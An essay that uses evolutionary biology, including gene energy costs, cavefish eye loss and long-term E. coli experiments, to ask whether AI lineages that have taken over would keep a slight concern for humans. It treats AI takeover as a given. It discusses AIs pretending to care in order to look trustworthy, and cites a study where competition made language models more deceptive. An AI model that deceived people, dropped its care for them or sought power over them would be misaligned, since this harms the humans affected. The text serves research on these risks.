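Some traits of real organisms use as little as a billionth of the organism's energy. Lynch and Marinov, in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015), calculated how much energy a cell uses for a gene, measured in ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022) builds on their figures. A bacterium the size of *E. coli* needs about 30 billion ATP to build itself, and each extra letter of DNA takes about 100, or three billionths of the total. The chapter multiplies this share by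 ln 2 to get a selection coefficient, the same conversion as the earlier s ≈ c × ln w for a lineage that doubles every generation.

| | Bacterium | Yeast | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unused DNA letter, as a share of the cell's energy | 3 × 10^−9 | 10^−10 | 10^−11 |
| 1,000 unused letters | 3 × 10^−6 | 10^−7 | 10^−8 |
| Typical effective population size | 10^8 | 10^6 to 10^8 | 10^4 to 10^6 |

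The share of its energy that a bacterium uses to carry one unused letter of DNA is about seven times Earth's share of the Sun's output. Selection in a typical bacterial population can remove ten unused letters, but it can't reliably remove one. An animal cell could carry 100,000 unused letters with about a millionth of its energy, which is too little for selection to act on in a vertebrate with an effective population of 10,000.

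Genomes fit this pattern. In most bacteria, less than 5% of the DNA lies between genes, while in animals and land plants, often less than 5% codes for proteins. The proteins that bacteria make most also use amino acids that take nearly 10% less energy to make, on average, than those in rarely made proteins. In yeast the difference is only 1%.

Using a gene takes much more energy than carrying it. According to the chapter's figures, a typical bacterial gene has about 1,700 copies of its protein in the cell, and making them takes roughly one part in 2,000 of the cell's energy, nearly 200 times as much as copying the gene's DNA. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* reports that duplicating any yeast gene, and so doubling its output, takes enough energy for selection to act against it. An AI's concern is similar, since it uses almost no resources until the AI acts on it.

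A neutral trait can still decay. The 2022 chapter points out that selection maintains a gene only if its net benefit is larger than about 1/N. Otherwise, random mutations can gradually disable it. The disabled DNA may remain for a very long time, because carrying it does too little harm for selection to remove it. An AI lineage could similarly keep passing on a file about protecting humans long after errors had made its instructions useless.

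### Spores and cavefish

Some bacteria survive harsh conditions as spores, which are dormant and extremely tough. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026) estimate in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* that forming a spore and reviving from it takes about 10% of a bacterium's energy budget. Many lineages have lost the ability to form spores, perhaps because they lived where they could always keep growing. A bacterium that never forms spores still spends energy copying the genes for making them. Selection could favor deleting those genes to save that energy, or random mutations to single DNA letters could gradually ruin them.

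To compare the two, Karakoç and colleagues divided the rate at which useful deletions take over by the rate at which neutral changes do:

2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns)) × (deletion rate / single-letter change rate)

Single-letter changes happen nearly three times as often as deletions. But deleting about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene, saves enough energy for selection to more than offset the rarity of deletions. Earlier models predicted that neutral decay could remove the ability within about 100 million generations. The study concludes that selection can drive the loss alongside neutral decay.

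The first part of the formula shows how much selection speeds up the loss of an AI's concern after an error has occurred. With a million lineages and s at 4.5 × 10^−10, a successor without the concern is only 0.05% more likely to take over than by chance, so the error rate effectively determines how fast the concern is lost. With a trillion lineages, the successor is 900 times as likely to take over as by chance, though displacing all the other lineages would take more than 100 billion generations.

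Eyes use far more energy than unused DNA. Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes, while surface fish of the same species still have them. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* found that vision takes 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. If a 5% energy saving gave blind fish a 5% reproductive advantage per generation, the ratio of fish with eyes to fish without would halve every 14 generations.

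Biologists still disagree about whether that saving explains the loss. Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) report in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* that genes behind the cavefish's eyes and pigment show signs that selection favored disabling them. But *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes cave fish that have lost their eyes but still produce electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. Their fields were stronger on average than those of nearby surface fish, so the study argues that food wasn't scarce and that selection probably contributed little to the loss of their eyes.

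Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, think both processes probably contribute. They note that cavefish embryos begin to grow eyes that later degenerate, so any energy saving probably comes from not maintaining them. They also object that most earlier studies tested for only one of the two processes.

A 5% drain on resources is about 100 million times Earth's share of the sunlight, and even at that size selection may not be the whole explanation. For a concern that takes less than a billionth of an AI's resources, errors are a more likely danger than selection. But an AI, unlike a fish, could notice and correct the errors.

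### Unused abilities in *E. coli*

The best experimental evidence comes from Richard Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, which have grown since 1988 with glucose as almost their only usable food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it doubles about 6.6 times. The bacteria have little use for the ability to grow on most other foods, so biologists can see how quickly that ability decays.

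In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski measured how well the bacteria respired on other foods after 20,000 generations. Respiration had declined on many of them, often in the same way in several populations. Losses weren't significantly greater in the populations that had evolved much higher mutation rates. Cooper and Lenski concluded that selection had caused the losses by favoring mutations that helped the bacteria on glucose but made them worse at using other foods.

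Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the respiration test showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved. They measured growth directly instead. Across the foods they tested, they found 165 gains and 99 losses after 20,000 generations, and 119 gains and 167 losses after 50,000.

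Most of the later losses came from strains with high mutation rates, which can be about a hundred times the normal rate. These strains had 39 gains and 115 losses, while strains with normal rates had 80 gains and 52 losses. Leiby and Marx concluded that accumulated mutations were the main cause of the losses. Some of the damage was reversible. In 35 of 61 cases where a high-mutation strain could no longer grow on a food at 37 °C, it grew again at 30 °C, perhaps because its damaged proteins were more stable at the lower temperature.

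Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted that mutations caused the later losses but attributed the early ones to selection. At the normal rate of about one mutation per thousand genome copies, only about 20 neutral mutations would have spread through a whole population in 20,000 generations. He thought these were too few to explain the early losses, especially since different populations had lost the same abilities.

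Resistance to antibiotics also declined in the bacteria, which never encountered any during the experiment. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that evolved bacteria were clearly more sensitive than their ancestor ten times as often as they were clearly more resistant. Either process could in principle explain this.

The most useful comparison for AIs is between the strains with normal and high mutation rates. At the normal rate, 50,000 generations of disuse did no net damage to growth on other foods, and that is more generations than AIs would need to spread galaxy by galaxy across the reachable universe. In strains with about a hundred times as many mutations, most of the changes were losses. These numbers don't apply directly to AIs, because most mutations miss the genes for any one ability, whereas μ includes only errors that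 remove the concern. Error rates can also change. Half of Lenski's populations evolved high mutation rates, and AIs that keep redesigning themselves might also evolve high error rates.

### Copying a file

Computers can copy far more accurately than cells. *Bacillus subtilis*, the spore-forming bacterium that Karakoç and colleagues studied, changes about one DNA letter for every 700 copies of its genome. An AI could store several copies of its goals and replace any part that differed from the majority. If each copy of an instruction has an independent chance ε of damage per generation, the chance that at least two out of three are damaged is about

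3 × ε²

If ε is one in a million, that chance is 3 × 10^−12. With five copies, at least three would have to fail, and the chance of that is about 10^−17. At that rate, only about one lineage in 100 million would lose the concern over a billion generations.

Error-correcting codes do the same job with less storage by adding data that lets a computer find and repair damage. An AI could also check each copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. A 256-bit checksum would miss random damage in about one in 10^77 cases.

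The main weakness is that copies might not fail independently. A bug in the checking software or an attack by a rival could corrupt all of them at once. An AI could also copy its goals perfectly, only for them to change as it learned. In today's neural networks, the same numbers hold knowledge and goals, so to keep its goals fixed, such an AI would have to stop learning or regularly compare its behavior with that of an older copy.

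File copying would protect a slight concern for humans as well as it protects the AI's main goals, because the same checks cover the whole file. To preserve the concern, the AI would only have to avoid deliberately leaving it out, which wouldn't require caring much about humans.

An old copy could also restore the concern if it disappeared. Forni and colleagues describe animals that have regained lost traits, such as a molar in the Eurasian lynx and wings in some stick insects. They argue that this usually happens because part of the genetic machinery for the trait survived. Simulations they cite suggest that the chance of reactivating a long gene falls sharply after about a million years. A well-kept archive could last much longer, but an AI that no longer cared about humans would have no reason to use it to restore the concern.

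### Training a successor

An AI that builds a successor with a different design may not be able to pass on its goals by copying a file. It may have to train the new system and hope that training produces the same goals. Developers face this problem today when they train a new model and try to shape its behavior again.

A slight concern would be especially easy to lose this way. Suppose the successor learns by imitating its predecessor's decisions, and the concern affects only one in a billion of them. A training set of a billion decisions would contain about one example. The predecessor could write down that it wants humans to live, but it would still have to check that the successor shared this goal.

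Tests alone couldn't show that the error rate was extremely low. If an AI trains n successors independently and every one passes a perfect test for the concern, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Errors would match the selection against leaving Earth its sunlight at a rate of 4.5 × 10^−10. To show that they were rarer than that, the AI would have to train nearly seven billion successors. AIs could avoid training so many if they had a method they trusted for reading a system's goals directly.

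Redesigns might be much rarer than copies. If AIs eventually settled on a mature design, they could then copy it as a file, and the concern's survival would depend mostly on how many redesigns came before. Over 20 redesigns, the concern survives 82% of the time if each has a 1% chance of removing it, and 36% of the time if each has a 5% chance. If one lineage controls the Solar System and replaces all its AIs with each new design, a single failure could remove the concern everywhere. The lineage could reduce that risk by leaving an unchanged older copy in charge of protecting humans.

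Most of the redesigns would probably come early, when AIs had the least power available for checking that each one preserved the concern. A billionth of the power humanity uses today is about 20 kilowatts, roughly enough to run two AI servers. AIs that used the Sun's whole output could do a great deal of testing with a billionth of it, which is about 20,000 times the power humanity uses today.

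## Selection on traits linked to the concern

Even if every successor inherited the concern, a lineage's growth would depend on much more than the resources it devotes to humans. AIs that care slightly about people might also be more honest than other AIs, slower to build successors, or easier to trust. If such differences slowed their growth by 0.1% per generation, the odds that an AI has the concern would halve in about 700 generations. The odds would double in about the same time if the differences instead sped up growth by 0.1%. Either effect is a million times as large as a one-billionth reduction in growth from devoting resources to humans.

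### Adding up the differences

The Price equation, which Hendrycks used to argue that selection applies to AIs, shows how to count these differences. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the full version:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a lineage's value for the trait, and w is its growth factor divided by the population's average. The second term is the average difference between successors and their predecessors, weighted by w, so copying errors belong there. The first term is selection. If z is 1 for lineages with the concern and 0 for the rest, and a share p have it, then

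Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p) × (average w with the concern − average w without it)

The difference in brackets includes everything that makes one group grow faster than the other, whether or not the concern causes it. Gardner points out that the equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. To make a prediction, someone would have to measure how fast each group grows, which nobody can do for AIs that don't exist yet.

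It's still possible to work out how strong a link would need to be. Suppose the concern itself slows a lineage by a fraction c, and some other trait slows it by b. If a share q₁ of the lineages with the concern have the other trait, and a share q₀ of the lineages without it, the selection coefficient against the concern is roughly

s = c + b × (q₁ − q₀)

If the other trait speeds up growth, b is negative. If it slows growth by 1%, and occurs in 55% of lineages with the concern and 45% of those without, the second part of s is 0.1%.

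Luck alone would usually create a larger gap in growth between lineages with and without the concern than the billionth by which the concern directly slows growth. Suppose half of a million lineages have the concern, and each lineage has an even chance of having the trait that changes growth by 1%. The shares of the two groups that have the trait will typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points, which makes one group grow faster by one part in 100,000. That gap is ten thousand times the direct effect, and it is as likely to help the concern as to harm it. Luck would typically produce a gap as small as a billionth only if there were about 100 trillion lineages.

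But such a gap doesn't last, because in both groups the lineages without the 1% trait gradually replace those with it. With the 55% and 45% above, the odds of having the concern fall from 1 to about 0.82 over several hundred generations and then stop falling, apart from the effect of direct selection against the concern. The odds keep halving every 700 generations only if something keeps recreating the link, for example if AIs with the concern can't lose the 1% trait without losing the concern too.

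### Hitchhiking

When parents mix their genes, a useful gene soon ends up alongside many different versions of the others. A lineage that copies itself whole keeps all its traits together. If it wins because of a better design, its other traits spread too, an effect biologists call hitchhiking. A concern for humans, or the lack of one, could spread this way.

Waite (2013), in *Environmental Stress Can Favor Cooperation by Triggering an Adaptive Race*, measured how strong selection against cooperation can be in yeast. He engineered two strains that needed each other because each released a nutrient the other couldn't make. He then added a cheater strain that used one of the nutrients and released nothing. When nutrients were plentiful, the cheaters had a 1.8% advantage over the cooperators they competed with. At that rate, cheaters starting in equal numbers would outnumber those cooperators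 by about 2 to 1 after 40 generations.

Instead, some cultures ended up with 280 cheaters for every cooperator, while in others cooperators led by 16 to 1. Cooperators won in 31 of 64 cultures. The yeast had been short of a nutrient, and mutations that helped cells take it up gave an advantage far larger than 1.8%. Waite estimated that the winning mutants doubled about every 3.4 hours, compared with 18.5 hours for their ancestors. Whichever strain got the best mutation first took over the culture. When he changed the starting ratio of cooperators to cheaters, the ratio of cultures each strain won changed to match.

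If AIs compete in the same way, a concern that 70% of lineages have at the start has about a 70% chance of becoming universal, and a direct disadvantage of a billionth makes almost no difference. Hitchhiking also works much faster than drift. Among a trillion lineages, drift would take more than a trillion generations to leave only one, while a single lineage that grew 10% faster than the rest could replace them all in fewer than 600 generations. A huge population therefore keeps its original mix only if no lineage greatly outgrows the others.

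In the yeast experiment, cheaters that won soon died out because they had destroyed the supply of nutrients they lived on. This wouldn't happen to AIs that dropped their concern for humans, because they wouldn't need humans for anything.

The cooperators' disadvantage was also millions of times larger than a billionth. The concern may be more like a mutation in the yeast gene ELO1. Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) found it in one of their cultures in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*. By generation 545, yeast from that culture had become 4.3% fitter than its ancestor. The researchers crossed it with the ancestor to separate the mutations and found that two of them were useful. The ELO1 mutation didn't affect fitness, but it had spread to the whole population along with those two.

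Crossing can also break the link between a trait and a helpful mutation before the mutation decides which strain wins. For a later paper, *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, researchers crossed a cooperator that had one of the winning mutations with an ordinary cheater, to get cooperators and cheaters that both had it. Luck in finding the mutation would then matter less. AIs could do something similar by copying a rival's design without its goals. Hitchhiking would then matter mostly for improvements that rivals couldn't copy, or that came too quickly for them to catch up.

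Improvements are also more likely to appear first in whichever group is larger. In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* (2012), Morgan, Quigley and colleagues mixed cooperators, bacteria that release a substance for collecting iron, with cheats that use the substance without releasing any. Over two days, cheats became more common even when they started as one cell in 10,000. Over about 40 generations in an unfamiliar environment, cheats that started at 0.1% or less became rarer, because useful mutations mostly arose in the more numerous cooperators. While technology was still improving, a similar effect would favor a slight concern for humans if nearly all AIs had it, and work against it if only a few did.

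Training can produce hitchhiking inside a single AI. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)* uses the Price equation to follow traits that change during a language model's training even though the reward doesn't target them. An AI that trained its successors to win contests could lose its concern for humans this way if the highest-scoring attempts happened to come from versions that cared less.

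### Traits that would slow a lineage down

An AI that cares about humans might refuse to lie or steal, and a rival without such scruples would have more strategies available. Carlsmith lists this as one reason good values might lose to others. There is some evidence that competition makes language models less scrupulous. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each task, a model wrote two messages, a simulated audience chose between them, and the model learned from the winner. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

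Deception explains at most a small part of the gains in sales. After one kind of training, the Llama model wrote sales pitches that audiences preferred to the original model's about 56% of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, deception would explain only about 0.3 of the 6 percentage points gained over an even split. On social media, the same model became more engaging while spreading less disinformation.

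A scruple that slowed an AI's growth by 0.3% would be three million times as large a disadvantage as spending a billionth of its resources on humans. An AI that valued humans that little wouldn't accept a 0.3% loss for their sake, so if it kept the scruple, it would have to be for another reason, perhaps because the same training had produced both the scruple and the concern. Selection would then favor AIs that lost the scruple, and the concern would disappear with it only if the two were hard to separate.

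Caution about making successors is different, because it also protects the concern. Carlsmith notes that AIs that don't mind what their successors value can save the effort of checking them. Suppose half the lineages start with the concern, and checking slows growth by 0.1% per generation but prevents copying errors that would otherwise remove the concern from 1% of successors. After the 111 doublings needed to fill the reachable universe, about 47% of lineages still have the concern if those with it check their successors, compared with about 16% if they don't. Lineages without the concern could skip these checks, but they would need similar ones to preserve their other goals.

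Carlsmith counts the need to protect frail humans as a weakness, but it would matter less because an AI with a slight concern would give up at most a billionth of its resources for them. It would lose more than that only if it misjudged the situation or followed a rigid rule against killing people. Rivals could exploit such a rule, for instance by building factories in the middle of cities, where the AI would hesitate to attack them.

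### Whether competition would reward kindness

Selection might favor some traits linked to the concern. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition often produces cooperative values instead of destroying them. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight each other, so people, like many other animals, evolved to feel friendship and kindness, and also anger at those who cheat. He thinks a society of competing AIs might develop similar drives for the same reasons.

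He also questioned the idea that intense competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean and remain very diverse. When one type becomes common, others evolve to counter it, which gives rarer types an advantage. The same effect could preserve AIs with a concern for humans if they competed differently from other AIs, but spending a billionth of their resources on humans would hardly make them different enough to benefit.

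Millidge gave several conditions for cooperative values to evolve. The table applies them to AIs that have already taken over.

| Condition | Between rival AIs | Between AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible, if no AI gets far ahead | Humans have almost no power |
| Both sides gain from dealing with each other | Likely, if their goals don't conflict completely | Humans have little to offer |
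| Defection is possible, and others can punish it | Depends on how well AIs can monitor each other | Humans can't punish AIs |
| Memory and reputation | Probably better than among people | Humans would remember, but couldn't act on it |
| Good communication | Probably much better than among people | Slow for AIs |
| Too little computing power to calculate when betrayal pays | Uncertain | Easy to calculate, because humans can't retaliate |

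Humans meet almost none of the conditions. One commenter on the talk saw no good reason to be confident that coalitions of AIs would include humans, and another said that people's treatment of other species was not encouraging. Millidge agreed that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans".

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, serving humans slows an AI's reproduction, but humans can reward the AIs that serve them and give them priority when restoring AIs after a disaster. Selection can favor service only if humans direct this help at the AIs that serve them. If every AI gets the same help, those that serve humans reproduce more slowly and gain nothing in return. After a takeover, humans would have no help to give, so selection in the model would work against the concern. But if the concern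 slowed reproduction by only a billionth, selection against it would still take hundreds of millions of generations.

Other AIs might provide the reward instead. An AI that keeps a promise to people who can't enforce it gives potential partners a reason to trust it. Weaker AIs might especially care about this, because they could be the next to lose everything to a stronger one. The reward wouldn't have to be large. If a trade agreement made a lineage grow 1% faster, and sparing humans took a billionth of its resources, sparing them would be a net benefit as long as it raised the chance of getting the agreement by more than one in ten million.

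But keeping a promise is weak evidence of good character when it takes only a billionth of an AI's resources. An AI that planned to betray its partners could also spare humans to look trustworthy. People would be safe while the pretense was useful, but selection would favor pretending to care as much as actually caring. AIs that could read each other's goals would spot the pretense, but they could also see directly whether a partner was trustworthy, so they would learn little more from how it treated humans.

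Kindness that AIs learned because it benefited them might not last either. One commenter on Millidge's talk distinguished valuing friendship for its own sake from habits that serve some other goal. Such habits are easy to drop, as when children grow up and stop asking their parents for lifts. An AI that was considerate towards other AIs because they could retaliate could easily make an exception for humans if they couldn't.

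Experiments with language models support Millidge on cooperation between equals. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems (2026)* describes earlier work in which ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers turned the strategies into programs and simulated their evolution. Cooperative strategies usually came to dominate when the starting population was balanced. But every player could punish a betrayal in the next round. The game would resemble the situation after a takeover only if it included a player that could never punish anyone, and other players that cared how that player was treated.

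### How large the links would have to be

Linked traits can slow lineages with the concern far more than the concern itself does and still make little difference, because the number of generations is limited. To halve the odds over 111 doublings, linked traits would have to slow these lineages by about 0.6% per generation. Over 5,000 hops from galaxy to galaxy, 0.014% would be enough. A slowdown of less than a billionth per generation could halve the odds only over something like a billion generations, and by then the direct slowdown from leaving Earth its sunlight would matter about as much.

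Helpful links would have to be just as large to double the odds. They would also depend on other AIs favoring lineages that spare humans over lineages that only pretend to care or don't bother. To make up for a month's delay in a race on Earth where industry doubles every year, a lineage's reputation for sparing humans would have to bring in about 6% more resources before the AIs divided up the Solar System.
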